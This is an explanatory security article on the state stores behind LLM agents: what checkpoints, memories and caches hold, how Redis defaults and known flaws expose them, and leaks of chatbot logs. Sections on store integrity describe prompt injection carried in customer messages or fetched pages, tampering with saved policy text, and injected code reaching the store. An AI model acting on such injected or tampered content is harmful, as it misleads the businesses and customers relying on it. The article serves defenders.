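# Security of the state stores behind LLM agents: what they expose when access control is missing

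## What does an LLM agent keep in its state store, and why?

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action, such as looking up a customer's order, searching the web or issuing a refund, and ordinary code carries it out. The code then passes the result back to the model, which chooses the next action. Between steps, the program keeps its work in a state store, which is a database, cache or file outside the model. The store holds the conversation so far, the results from tools and whatever else the agent needs to continue. Redis and its fork Valkey are common choices. Both are key-value stores, databases that return the value stored under a given key, and both work in memory, which makes them fast enough to consult at every step.

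An LLM agent's state store is more like a set of case files on the people the agent has dealt with than a disposable cache. The agent acts on these records when it reads them back. The store's security therefore depends on who can read the records and who can change them, and both are hard to judge without knowing what the records are.

### Why a model needs a store at all

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface to the Claude models is stateless by default, so the application has to send the whole conversation with every request. If a customer types "yes, go ahead", the model receives only those three words unless the application also sends the earlier messages. The application must also send back, unchanged, any request the model made for a tool. Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier assistant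 messages themselves, and a stateless interface has no earlier copy to compare them with.

Providers can also store the conversation history. Anthropic has a beta feature that keeps a message thread on its servers, so each request carries only the new messages. OpenAI saves model responses by default and offers longer-lived conversation objects. These features reduce what the application has to store but don't eliminate it. A developer who runs agents in sessions hosted by OpenAI still has to save the session ID with the application's own conversation state, because the application can't return to the conversation without it.

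LangChain, the company behind the agent framework LangGraph, lists several reasons to save state besides continuing a conversation: a person can inspect and approve a step before the agent takes it, a run can restart from its last good step after a crash, and a developer can replay an old run to find out what went wrong. A busy service also needs saved state because it has many agent workers, the server processes that run the agent, call the model and load the agent's state. A customer's second message may well reach a different worker from the first, and that worker can retrieve the earlier conversation only from the store.

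### The agent loop

One continuing exchange with an agent is a session; LangGraph's word for it is a thread. Each session has an ID, and the worker files the session's state under it. The loop then runs like this:

1. The worker takes the session ID from the incoming request and loads whatever the store holds under it.
2. It builds the model's input, or context, from the developer's standing instructions, the loaded history, any other stored material that seems relevant, and the new message.
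3. It sends the context to the model, which returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, consisting of a function's name and the arguments to run it with.
4. If the model has asked for a tool, the worker runs it and adds the output, the tool result, to the history.
5. It saves the new state and returns to step 2, or stops if the model has given its answer.

In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) express step 2 as a formula, simplified here to *C = A(I, H, p, q)*. *C* is the context, *I* the system's or developer's instructions, *H* the history of the current session, *p* the stored information that the system fetches for this step, *q* the current input, and *A* the procedure that assembles them. They distinguish *p* from *P*, everything that can outlast the session, because much of what a system stores never reaches the model. Only the part of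 *P* that is fetched as *p* can influence the next action.

Xie and colleagues treat *H* as lasting only as long as its session. In the frameworks described here, *H* also comes from the state store, so only the instructions and the new message come from elsewhere. Even the instructions may be partly stored. OpenClaw, the agent framework that Xu and Chen (2026) use as their case study in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, assembles its system prompt partly from workspace files, and its persistent state includes identity settings as well as the session history.

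Frameworks differ in how often they access the state store. *Sessions*, the documentation for session storage in OpenAI's Agents SDK (a library for building agents), describes one load and one save per run, which can involve several model calls. The library puts the session's history before the new input, then stores everything the run produced, including tool calls. LangGraph normally writes at every step, so it leaves a much more detailed record.

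### An inventory of the records

Most obviously, an agent's state store holds the conversation. Redis, the company that develops the database, has a guide, updated in June 2026, to building agent memory from ordinary Redis commands. Its sample code stores each live session as a hash (a set of named fields) under a key of the form `agent:session:<thread_id>`. The fields hold the user's name, the agent's name, the session's goal, a scratchpad for working notes, a turn counter, two timestamps and a list of up to 20 recent turns. One command returns all the fields. Redis's managed memory service instead splits the conversation into events, each with a session ID, an actor ID, a role (such as user or assistant), the text, the time, and free-form metadata such as the customer's browser.

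Key names can reveal information even if no one reads the values. The AgentScope framework builds its Redis keys from the user and session IDs, and OpenAI suggests naming sessions after a user or a support ticket.

The agent stores tool calls and their results in the same history because the model has to read them in the next request. A tool call records what the agent tried to do and with which arguments. A tool result can contain any kind of data, such as a calendar, a web page, or a row from a customer table. Some designs also cache results separately so the agent doesn't have to repeat a slow lookup. AWS's *Types of agentic memory* recommends Valkey lists for the ordered chat history, hashes for session metadata, and plain strings with an expiry time for cached tool results.

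#### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's whole working state at one step, from which the agent can resume. The checkpointer is the framework component that writes checkpoints to the store and loads them. LangGraph, for example, has checkpointers for SQLite, PostgreSQL, MongoDB, Redis and other stores. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) reports that LangGraph has over 50 million downloads a month.

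A LangGraph agent is a graph of functions, called nodes. One node might call the model and another might run tools. The nodes communicate through named variables, called channels, one of which typically holds the list of messages. The framework runs the graph in "super-steps". In each super-step, it runs every node that is due and then saves a checkpoint. In LangChain's example, a graph that runs node A and then node B leaves four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, one after A and one after B.

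The SQLite version stores a whole checkpoint in a single row of a table named `checkpoints`, as Porat shows. The PostgreSQL version spreads the same information over three tables. LangChain's *UPSERT_CHECKPOINTS_SQL* and *INSERT_CHECKPOINT_WRITES_SQL* contain the commands that fill two of them, and CockroachDB's notes to a checkpointer modelled on the PostgreSQL one explain what all three are for.

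| Table | Columns | What one row holds |
|---|---|---|
| `checkpoints` | `thread_id`, `checkpoint_ns`, `checkpoint_id`, `parent_checkpoint_id`, `checkpoint`, `metadata` | The frame of one saved state, with a link to the state before it |
| `checkpoint_blobs` | `thread_id`, `checkpoint_ns`, `channel`, `version`, `type`, `blob` | The value of one channel at one version, such as the message list after the third step |
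| `checkpoint_writes` | The first three columns of `checkpoints`, then `task_id` and `task_path` for the task, `idx` for the order of its writes, and `channel`, `type` and `blob` for the output itself | One piece of output from one node, saved as soon as the node finishes |

The first three columns of `checkpoints` identify a row. `thread_id` identifies the session. `checkpoint_ns`, the namespace, is empty for the main graph and otherwise names the subgraph that produced the state, which matters when one agent hands part of a job to another. `checkpoint_id` identifies the step. When the worker loads a session, it normally gives only the thread ID, and the checkpointer returns the latest checkpoint. LangChain's *SELECT_SQL*, the query in one variant of the PostgreSQL checkpointer, reads the frame, uses its list of channel versions to fetch the matching blobs, and attaches the pending writes.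 A list request without a thread ID returns the checkpoints of every thread, which LangChain offers as a convenience for admin and debugging pages.

The checkpoint object in LangChain's *langgraph.checkpoint* has six main fields: a format version, a timestamp, an ID, the channel values, the channel versions, and a record of which versions each node has already processed. The framework uses the last field to work out which node to run next, so a checkpoint holds the agent's place in the program as well as its data. A separate `metadata` column holds readable JSON, which in Porat's example contains a user ID, a step number and the source of the step. The channel values are stored as bytes, and the `type` column indicates how to decode them. Turning stored bytes back into program objects is called deserialization, and it is unsafe when the bytes can determine which code runs.

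Checkpoints contain a lot of duplicate data. In the two-node example, one channel accumulates values, so it holds "a" after the first node and "a" and "b" after the second, which leaves two copies of "a" in the store. A message list grows in the same way, so a tool result from early in a conversation is copied into every later checkpoint. LangGraph has a newer kind of channel that rebuilds its latest value from older checkpoints. This should reduce the copying, but the older checkpoints must then be kept.

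GitLab's agent product follows the same pattern as the framework's sample code. *Dedup incremental checkpoint blobs for redundant delta sends*, a change proposed in August 2026, concerns a PostgreSQL table of agent checkpoint blobs with columns for the project, workflow, channel, version and data. A state store can therefore be in a database the company already runs, rather than in Redis or another separate product.

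#### Retrieved text, memories and cached answers

Agents often look things up in documents too long to send to the model whole. The usual method cuts each document into passages and represents each passage with an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning. A vector store holds these embeddings, usually with the original text beside them. When a question comes in, the system computes its embedding and fetches the passages whose embeddings are nearest. A passage fetched this way is called a retrieved chunk. Once the worker adds it to the message history, it becomes part of the saved state, like any tool result.

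Long-term memory applies the same method to the agent's own conversations. The Redis guide stores each memory as a document under `agent:mem:<id>`, containing the sentence itself, an embedding of 384 numbers, the user, the source thread, a creation time and a count of how often the same fact has recurred. To recall a memory, the software measures the cosine distance between embeddings, which is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. By default, it discards anything beyond 0.55. The guide also keeps a log of the agent's actions under `agent:events:<thread_id>`. Every turn involves the session hash, long-term memory and the event log, so a single remark by a user can be stored in both the session hash and a memory, with an accompanying event in the log.

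A semantic cache stores earlier model answers and reuses one when a new question's embedding is close enough to an old question's, which saves the cost of a model call. Redis includes one in the same library that stores sessions for OpenAI's Agents SDK. Cached answers can outlive the conversation they came from and reach other users, so a wrong or planted answer may spread.

#### Operational data

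The last group of records has nothing to do with what anyone said. Open WebUI, a chat interface that organizations can host themselves, supplies a good list, which happens to be public because of a software advisory, OSV's *GHSA-3x8w-4f7p-xxc2* (2026). Its Redis keys include:

- `tool_servers` and `terminal_servers`, the lists of outside services whose tools the model may use;
- one key for each login token that the system has revoked;
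- rate-limit counters, with the user's email address in the key name;
- a channel of commands for running tasks.

Besides conversation memory, the state store holds values that control the application around the model. They determine where tool calls go, whether an old login still works, and how many requests a user may send. The application keeps them in Redis because every worker needs access to the same values at once.

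These layouts come from documentation, sample code and one advisory. They show what the software writes when developers follow the instructions, but a particular company's store may hold more or less.

#### The other "KV cache"

The key-value store discussed here holds text and program state and belongs to the application. It is different from the attention KV cache, which belongs to the model server. Inside a model, each attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). To produce the next token, the layer compares that position's query vector *q* with all the keys so far and takes a weighted average of the values, softmax(*qKᵀ*/√*d*)*V*, where *K* and *V* are the stacked keys and values and *d* is the number of entries in a key vector. The vectors for earlier tokens do not change, so the server keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, instead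 of computing them again. The cached numbers are meaningful only within that model, and an agent worker never reads them.

### One refund, record by record

Suppose an online shop that sells kitchen goods uses an agent to answer support messages. The shop's primary database, which runs on PostgreSQL, is the system of record for customers, orders and refunds. The agent's state store is a Redis server that holds LangGraph checkpoints, long-term memories, an event log, a semantic cache and operational keys.

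A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The model calls the `get_order` tool with that order number. The worker queries the primary database and receives the customer's name, email address and delivery address, the item, the price of £62, the last four digits of a bank card and a payment reference. The model then calls `search_policy` and receives two passages of the returns policy: the shop refunds damaged goods in full within 30 days of delivery, and staff must approve any refund above £200. The model therefore calls `issue_refund` for £62. The payment service returns a refund number, the primary database records the refund, and the model generates a reply to the customer that the money is on its way.

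The session leaves the following behind in the state store.

| Record | Contents | Copied from the primary database? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Complaint and order number | No; the customer typed it |
| Tool calls | Three function names with their arguments | In part: the amount and payment reference come from the order |
| Order result | Name, email, address, item, price, card digits, payment reference | Yes, all of it |
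| Policy passages | Two paragraphs of the returns policy | No; they come from a company document |
| Refund result | Refund number, amount, status | The primary database holds the same facts |
| Model's final reply | Confirmation with the item and the amount | In part |
| Checkpoints and pending writes | Everything above, repeated step by step | Yes, through the order and refund results |
| Checkpoint metadata | Customer ID, step number, source of the step | The customer ID |
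| Event log | One entry for each action | Order number and amount |
| Long-term memory | A sentence about the cracked kettle and the refund, with its embedding | Derived from it |
| Semantic cache entry | The question, its embedding and the answer | Only if the answer mentions the order |
| Operational keys | Tool-server list, token revocations, task commands, a rate-limit counter under the customer's email | The email address |

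The model node runs four times and the tool node three times, and each run produces a checkpoint. LangGraph adds an empty checkpoint and one for the input, for a total of nine. The order result first appears in the fourth checkpoint, so six checkpoints contain the customer's address, and the pending writes contain a seventh copy. If the customer moves and the shop updates its primary database, all seven copies keep the old address. They also remain if the shop deletes the address from that database at the customer's request.

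Developers can also replay a run from an earlier checkpoint. LangChain notes that the later nodes then execute again, including their requests to outside services. The seventh checkpoint in this session records the state after the model requested the refund but before the worker sent it. Replaying the run from there would send the £62 again unless the payment service rejected the duplicate.

### How long "temporary" data lasts

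Redis can attach an expiry time to a key, often abbreviated TTL for "time to live", and delete the key when the time is up. Whether an agent's records have one depends on the framework and on the developer. The change that added Redis sessions to OpenAI's SDK, OpenAI's *feat*, makes expiry an option, and AgentScope has none unless the developer sets it. For LangGraph, LangChain's *Persistence* warns that checkpoints accumulate over long conversations and suggests a scheduled job to delete old ones. Redis' *memory types* documents an open-source memory server, and Redis also publishes the default settings of its managed service. They differ widely:

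| System | Session state | Longer-lived records |
|---|---|---|
| Redis, Python guide | 1 hour after the last write | 7 days for memories of particular sessions; no expiry for general facts; about 1,000 log entries per thread |
| Redis, open-source memory server | 1 hour | Until someone deletes them |
| Redis, managed service | 1 day | 365 days |
| OpenAI, Redis sessions in the SDK | No expiry unless the developer sets one | None |
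| LangChain, LangGraph checkpoints in PostgreSQL | Until the operator prunes them | Depends on the application |
| Anthropic, message threads (beta) | 5 minutes after the last request; deletion within 1 hour of last use | None |
| OpenAI, provider-held state | 30 days for responses | No 30-day limit for conversations |

Data can last longer than a short expiry time suggests. In the Redis guide, every write restarts the clock, so a session with a message every fifty minutes never expires. Redis's managed service also reads active sessions every five minutes by default and extracts facts from them into long-term memory. The sentence about the refund would therefore stay for a year, even though the conversation about the kettle would disappear after a day. Filters that keep card numbers and similar data out of long-term memory are off by default, and turning them on leaves the session's own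 events as the application sent them.

When an operator edits the saved state in LangGraph, say to remove a card number, LangGraph creates a new checkpoint and keeps the original. LangChain's *PostgresSaver* describes two ways to prune a thread. One removes every checkpoint, write and blob. The other keeps only the latest checkpoint in each namespace, which saves space but removes little information, because the latest message list usually includes all the earlier messages. LangGraph can also write less to the store. According to LangChain, its "exit" mode saves nothing until the run ends or pauses, so if the process crashes before then, everything not yet saved is lost.

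Agent state can also remain in copies that the application doesn't access. Redis works in memory but by default also saves snapshots to disk, as requests-cache's *Source code for requests_cache.backends.redis* notes. Each snapshot contains whatever was in memory when it was taken. After a key expires and is removed from the running server, it remains in the last snapshot until Redis writes a new one, and in any backup of that snapshot for as long as the backup exists. A developer could also accidentally publish a snapshot of a test database along with the code. When OpenAI added Redis support, it also added the snapshot file `dump.rdb` to the list of files that its code repository ignores, which is a sensible precaution against this.

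The remaining kind of copy is a replica, a second server that receives every change from the first so that the service can survive a failure or spread reads across servers. Deletions normally reach the replica within moments, but if it loses its connection, it keeps the old data until it catches up. Connected or not, a replica is also a second place from which to read the entire store.

### Four terms for the security of a store

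Authentication establishes who is connecting, for instance by a password or a certificate. Authorization determines what that account may do. Redis uses an access control list (ACL) to specify which commands an account may run and which keys it may run them on. PostgreSQL offers finer control through row-level security, which uses rules to determine which rows an account may read or change. The shop could use it in the primary database to let a support account see only one region's orders. A store can have authentication without useful authorization. If every worker and maintenance script logs in with the same all-powerful account, they all need a password, but each can do anything once connected.

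Confidentiality means only those with permission can read the data. In the kettle example, it fails when a stranger reads the customer's address from a checkpoint. Integrity means only those with permission can change the data, and only in the ways they should. It fails when someone edits the saved policy passage so that staff approval starts at £20,000 instead of £200. The next model call would use the altered rule even though the primary database was unchanged.

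An attacker can also compromise the integrity of an agent's store through prompt injection, without connecting to the database. Prompt injection is text in the model's input that the model treats as instructions although nobody with authority gave them. The customer's complaint or a web page that a tool fetched could contain such text. The agent worker would use its own valid login to save the text with the rest of the history, then load it again at the next step.

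## How do attackers get access to the store?

A prompt injection reaches the store only through the agent worker, so the attacker can't choose exactly what gets saved or look at other people's records. A direct connection to the store allows both. There are four common ways to get one:

- The store accepts anyone on the internet without a password.
- It accepts anyone inside the company's network, so a foothold on one machine there is enough.
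- Its password is weak, widely shared or copied from a setup guide.
- The store's own software has a flaw that lets an attacker skip the login, or do more than the login allows.

An attacker can also exploit a flaw in the application to use its connection to the store. Porat describes one example, an injection through LangGraph's history filter.

Most of the evidence on these routes concerns Redis servers in general or other AI software that runs alongside agents. Very little of it comes from stores known to hold agent sessions.

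### What Redis accepts by default

Redis has had named accounts since version 6, released in 2020. A client that connects without logging in uses an account called `default`. On a new installation, the ACL rules for this account are essentially `on nopass ~* &* +@all`, so the account is active, needs no password, and may use every key, message channel and command. The older `requirepass` setting puts a password on this account but doesn't limit what a client may do after logging in. Valkey inherited these rules when it split from Redis in 2024.

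Protected mode, which Redis introduced in 2016, keeps outsiders from using the default account. While it is on and the account has no password, Redis serves only clients on the same machine and sends all others an error. The configuration file supplied with Redis also makes the server listen only for local connections. Before version 7.0, protected mode also stopped applying if the operator had listed the addresses to listen on. Newer versions check only for the password.

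Protected mode no longer blocks anyone once the operator sets a password. A server that listens on a public address can therefore be easier to break into with a weak password than with none, because strangers can connect and guess the password instead of being blocked by protected mode.

The official container image, by contrast, turns protected mode off and sets no password. A container is a packaged program with its own network address, so Redis treats a connection from an agent worker in another container as remote, and protected mode would refuse it. SecurityWeek says the image has no password because it is intended for internal networks. This setup is safe only while the port, the numbered address on which Redis takes connections, stays on a private network that the operator trusts. An operator who publishes the port on the host machine, perhaps to inspect the data from a laptop, opens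 the whole store to anyone who can reach that machine. On Linux, Docker writes its own firewall rules, so the port can be open even when the host's usual firewall settings appear to block it.

| Setup, with no password | Where Redis listens | Protected mode | Who can run commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain install with the supplied configuration file | The same machine only | On | Programs on that machine |
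| Redis started without a configuration file | Every network address of the machine | On | Programs on that machine; others get an error |
| Official container, port not published | The container's network | Off | Other containers on that network |
| Official container, port published | The container's network and the host's addresses | Off | Anyone who can reach the host |

A developer who tests an agent against a plain install and then deploys it with the container may not notice the change, because the agent works the same way with both. *RediShell*, published by the cloud security company Wiz on 6 October 2025, reports that 57% of cloud environments install Redis from container images, many without proper hardening.

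### How many servers are open to the internet

At the time, Wiz counted about 330,000 Redis instances exposed to the internet, about 60,000 of them without authentication. An earlier count by Censys (2022), which scans and catalogues internet services, found 350,675 reachable Redis services on 260,534 hosts, 39,405 of them without authentication. The total barely changed between the two counts, but the share without authentication rose from 11% to about 18%. The increase could be real, or it could come from different ways of counting. Wiz doesn't say how it scanned for the instances.

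In the Censys figures, 15% of the reachable services in China needed no login, compared with 5% in the United States.

The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans for exposed systems and alerts the networks that host them, keeps a running count of open Redis instances on a public dashboard. Its *Open Redis Report* includes only instances without any authentication, so its totals are comparable to Wiz's 60,000, not the 330,000. Shadowserver says recipients of these alerts should assume that the server is already compromised.

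These counts don't show how many of the servers hold agent state. Companies also use Redis for website logins, job queues and rate limits, and a scan that checks only whether a server answers doesn't reveal how it is used. Finding out would require looking at the keys, such as the `agent:session:` keys in Redis's sample code. The counts also leave out stores reachable only from inside a company.

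### What happens to an open server

The security company Imperva put a Redis server on the internet as a honeypot, a decoy that records attacks. Imperva's *Your Redis Server Looks Fine. That's the Problem* reports that the first visitors arrived within minutes, read the server's version number and left. A second group tested whether the server would accept a new name for its snapshot file. A server that does may let an outsider write files elsewhere on the machine. These visitors also left, apparently to add the address to a list.

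The real attack took a few seconds over a single connection. The attacker's program emptied the database, tried five ways to take over the machine, then deleted its tools and restored the settings it had changed, leaving only a new login key for the machine. Imperva recorded more than 1,200 attempts in a month, from ten addresses in six countries, and attributes them to one operator because they all carried the same key.

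Imperva notes that an emptied Redis server may look as if it had just restarted. If the kitchen shop's server were emptied, the shop would lose every live conversation and checkpoint. If the shop kept its revoked login tokens in Redis, as Open WebUI does, some of them might start working again.

One attacker's own records give an idea of how often such attacks succeed on real servers, which a honeypot can't show. *Redis Cryptomining Botnet Compromised 3,562 Servers, Exposed by the Operator's Own Files* describes the tools and logs that Hunt.io, which tracks attackers' infrastructure, found in an open web directory in June 2026. The operator had a list of 12,966 Redis servers and took over 3,562 of them in two runs to mine cryptocurrency. The attack failed on most of the others because they required a login. A third run, against 2,342 servers that had earlier accepted commands without a login,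 succeeded 72.6% of the time.

The victims' Redis versions ranged from 2.8.17 to 7.2.0. The method that worked used Redis's ordinary replication feature to make the victim's server write a file of the attacker's choosing. This method didn't rely on a bug, so updating Redis would not have stopped it, but requiring a password would have.

Both operators wanted the machine and showed no interest in the data, so their campaigns are weak evidence of how often attackers steal conversations, though their access would have let them do so.

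### Access from inside the network

Taking the store off the internet stops these scanners, but an attacker who already controls a machine on the same network may still be able to reach it. Wiz reports that more Redis instances are exposed to internal networks than to the internet, and that operators may give authentication less priority on internal networks. Without authentication, any host on the local network can connect. The attacker could get onto that network through a hacked web server, a stolen employee login or a malicious software package in an unrelated application.

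Agents give attackers additional ways to reach the store. If a tool runs model-written code in a container that shares a network with a passwordless Redis, an attacker who controls that code through prompt injection could also reach the store, and would no longer be limited to what the worker saves. The same applies if another team or an outside supplier runs a tool server on that network.

An attacker with inside access can sometimes bypass the live server and its password by reading the same records from a snapshot, a backup or a replica.

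### Weak, shared and example passwords

Redis is so fast that an outsider can try up to a million passwords a second against a modern machine, according to its sample configuration file. At that rate, an attacker could try every password of eight lowercase letters, about 209 billion of them, in 58 hours. A random password of 20 letters and digits would take far too long to guess this way.

A strong password can still leak. With `requirepass`, every worker, maintenance script and developer shares one password, so it tends to end up in many configuration files, and changing it means updating all of them at once. Clients also send it to Redis unencrypted unless the operator has turned on TLS, the standard encryption for network connections.

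The best recent figures on example passwords come from a different product, LiteLLM, an open-source gateway between a company's applications and the AI providers it pays for. Wiz's data put LiteLLM in roughly a third of cloud environments, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*. In February 2026, Wiz used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that 294 of them accepted the example administrator key from LiteLLM's setup guide. Of those, 191 had no key set and would have accepted any key, while the other 103 still used the example.

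A second scan in August found more than 85,000 instances, but Wiz believes most were honeypots or test systems, so the two totals aren't comparable. The Redis counts are also uncertain because they may include decoys.

The administrator of a LiteLLM gateway can see much of what a state store holds, because prompts and replies pass through the gateway. The administrator's key also gives access to the company's credentials for each AI provider. An administrator can tell the gateway to forward requests to any address, including internal ones, and in tests Wiz used this to obtain the cloud credentials of the machine the gateway ran on. Depending on what those credentials permit, an attacker could then reach a Redis server that has never been on the internet. The Hacker News found no report of anyone doing this to a real deployment.

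LiteLLM's security policy classifies a missing administrator key as a setup mistake, not a vulnerability. As of 9 September, the setup guide still showed the example key, with a comment below it that operators should replace it before real use.

### Flaws in the store's own software

Many serious flaws in Redis require the attacker to be "authenticated", but on a server without a password, every client counts as logged in to the default account. The flaws matter most on open servers, where they turn access to the data into control of the whole machine, and on well-run servers, where they can help an attacker with a limited account escape its limits.

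#### RediShell

Redis lets clients send it Lua scripts, which it runs in a sandbox meant to isolate them from the rest of the machine. RediShell (CVE-2025-49844) is a vulnerability that lets an attacker escape the sandbox. It relies on a use-after-free, a bug in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. If an attacker can fill that memory with other data before the program uses it again, the program may run the attacker's code.

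The bug had been in Redis for about 13 years when Wiz reported it in May 2025. Wiz gives its severity as 10.0 on the ten-point CVSS scale but notes that some listings have 9.9. When every other factor is at its worst, needing an ordinary account to exploit a flaw lowers its score only from 10.0 to 9.9.

Suppose the kitchen shop has a monitoring account that can read only the rate-limit counters but can still run scripts. Anyone with access to that account could use RediShell to take over the Redis process, which has every customer's conversation in memory. They could also search the machine for credentials to other services. An operator who can't update immediately can follow the advisory posted on Openwall (2025) and use ACLs to block the two script commands, `EVAL` and `EVALSHA`. Blocking them may break rate limiters and locks that depend on scripts.

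Redis and Valkey released patches on 3 October 2025. Six days later, ThaiCERT's *Critical Redis Vulnerability (CVSS 10.0) Enables Remote Code Execution* (2025) reported no attacks in the wild. Attackers have made more use of an older Lua escape, CVE-2022-0543, which affects only the Redis packages of Debian and related systems such as Ubuntu. Four years after its disclosure, it was one of the five methods attackers tried on Imperva's honeypot.

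#### Bugs found with AI

In July 2026, researchers posted on X that they had used Kimi K3, an AI model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to find 19 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Redis. Redis responded in *Security update* (Means, 2026) that the public material documented three distinct bugs, all of which other researchers had already reported through its bug bounty programme. Redis said it had seen no complete list or technical details for the rest.

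One of the three bugs is in Redis Streams, a data type for event logs, and the other two are in RedisBloom, a module for approximate statistics. Means doesn't say whether an attacker would need to log in. But all three bugs are in code that handles stored data, so an attacker would probably need to be able to run commands first, which requires a login on a password-protected server. By 27 July, Redis had published open-source fixes for two of the bugs and promised one for the third, which it had already fixed in its commercial software and cloud service.

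The next serious bug also came to light with the help of AI, through Valkey's developers. *Keeping up with AI* (Olson, Murphy and Patro, 2026) describes it. When TLS is on, the server keeps a list of connections that still have unread data and goes through them in turn. While it handles one connection, it stores the memory address of the next. If the first connection sends a command to close the next one, the server frees that memory and then tries to use it. Usually the server crashes, but an attacker who placed data in the freed memory first might be able to run code.

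Valkey's developers found the bug by using one language model to list possible flaws and a second to generate arguments against them. A person reviews a possible flaw only if it comes with a test that reliably crashes the server. The method has uncovered 34 real bugs in Valkey and its modules so far.

Debian's *CVE-2026-81934* confirms that Redis has the same flaw, which is numbered CVE-2026-81934 in Redis and CVE-2026-56684 in Valkey. The two records differ on whether the attacker must log in. OSV's *CVE-2026-56684* (2026) specifies an authenticated client, while the Redis record describes the attacker as unauthenticated and originally had a severity score of 9.8. Lakhani (2026), writing for Redis in *Security Advisory*, disputes this, saying that an attack needs a login, broad permissions and precise timing across several connections. Redis's own score is 7.5. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-81934*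 (2026) shows that by 31 August the public record had a score of 7.1, which assumes a login, but its description still said "unauthenticated". Valkey's account of the mechanism supports Redis's position, since the attack depends on running a command that closes another client's connection.

| Flaw | Login needed? | Fixed in Redis | Fixed in Valkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| RediShell (CVE-2025-49844) | Yes | 6.2.20, 7.2.11, 7.4.6, 8.0.4, 8.2.2 (ThaiCERT) | Patch of 3 October 2025 (Wiz) |
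| Three bugs in the Kimi K3 posts | Probably; Redis doesn't say | Two fixed in 8.8.1, six older branches and new RedisBloom releases; the third still to come for open-source users on 27 July 2026 (Means) | Not covered by Redis's statement |
| TLS flaw (CVE-2026-81934; in Valkey, CVE-2026-56684) | Yes | 6.2.24, 7.2.16, 7.4.11, 8.2.9, 8.4.6, 8.6.6, 8.8.2, 8.10.1 (Lakhani) | 7.2.14, 8.0.10, 8.1.9, 9.0.5, 9.1.1 (OSV) |

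An operator who installed Redis 8.8.1 in July needed another update in August. The version number doesn't always show whether a copy of Redis has been fixed, because Debian adds security fixes to older versions. Its fixed package for one Debian release is still numbered 7.0.15, and only the package suffix has changed. As of 27 August, Redis knew of no attacks on its customers through the TLS flaw.

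Operators will probably have to update more often. Valkey published five security advisories in its first 21 months and seven in the first eight months of 2026, even though it had stopped issuing them for crashes that only a logged-in client can cause.

#### ChromaDB

CVE-2026-45829, a flaw in the vector store ChromaDB, let attackers run code on the server even when it required a password. Tonglet (2026) describes the flaw in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, written for the security company HiddenLayer. A client that creates a collection of documents can name the model that computes the embeddings, and ChromaDB's Python server downloads that model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Some models come with their own code, and the client's request can tell the server to run it. The server did all this before checking the client's login, so an attacker without an account would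 receive an error message only after the server had run the attacker's code.

That code can read everything the server process can, including API keys and the stored documents. The flaw dates from version 1.0.0 and was still unpatched in version 1.5.8, as of May 2026. HiddenLayer first reported it in February and tried three more times to reach the developers before publishing. Of the exposed ChromaDB instances HiddenLayer found through Shodan, 73% ran version 1.0.0 or later. Not all of those were vulnerable, because the official container images have used ChromaDB's Rust server since 1.0.0, and that server doesn't have the flaw.

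Checking the login first would fix only part of the problem. HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) describes a related flaw, CVE-2026-45833, that lets a user with permission to update a collection make the server load a malicious model in the same way. It affected every Python release from 0.4.17 to the latest as of 12 June 2026. Hadrian, another security company, therefore proposes both moving the login check and removing the setting that allows a model's code to run.

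#### LMCache

LMCache, which stores the attention KV cache for model servers rather than agents' session records, often runs on the same internal network as the state store. A flaw in LMCache could therefore give attackers a foothold from which to reach the store. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that one network message could make LMCache's standalone server run an attacker's code, with no login. The cause is unsafe deserialization of pickle, a Python data format. The flaw, CVE-2026-105192, affected versions 0.3.9 to 0.5.5 and had no fix when the security company JFrog disclosed it on 7 October 2026.

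By default, the LMCache server accepts connections only from its own machine. But the project's example for Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, sets the server to listen on every network interface.

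## What does read access reveal?

Anyone who can read the kitchen shop's Redis server can copy all its data and search the copy later. The keys have descriptive names, the checkpoint metadata is plain JSON and the conversations are ordinary text, so finding the valuable records takes little skill. The harm depends on what customers typed, what the tools returned and which documents the agent looked up.

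Most published cases involve vector stores, cloud storage buckets and log databases rather than session stores. They are good evidence of what AI systems record, but weaker evidence of what a particular company's Redis server contains.

### What people tell a chatbot

Many people tell a chatbot far more than the kettle customer, who typed only a complaint and an order number. In October 2026, Cybernews, a security news site with its own research team, reported on an open Microsoft Azure storage bucket belonging to 302.ai, a service that passes its customers' requests on to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The bucket held 17.6 million files totaling 22.72 terabytes. Images, video and audio took up nearly all the space, but more than 144,000 of the files were chat logs, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026).

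The logs contained users' prompts, the model's replies, the name of the model, timestamps and token costs. Some logs also included users' dates of birth, genders, contact details or home addresses, which the users had probably given voluntarily. More than 26,000 ZIP files held conversation summaries and the files people had attached. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) also lists business documents among the contents.

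Several logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a well-known sex doll manufacturer, which Cybernews did not name. The chatbot's users had probably never heard of 302.ai. The files went offline after Cybernews contacted the company, and Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had copied them.

A session history contains the same kinds of prompts and replies as 302.ai's logs, and usually tool results as well, though it may cover a shorter period if the operator has set an expiry time. Unlike a session store, a bucket holds finished files. An agent doesn't normally load its working state from them, so changing a log there wouldn't change what the agent does next.

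The backend of Chat & Ask AI, an app built on other companies' models, was more like a session store. 404 Media reports that an independent researcher called Harry could read 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The app ran on Google Firebase, a platform for mobile apps, with settings that let almost anyone register as an "authenticated" user and read the stored data. Each user's file held the complete chat history with timestamps, the name the user had given the chatbot, its settings and the model behind it. Harry downloaded and analysed a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users.

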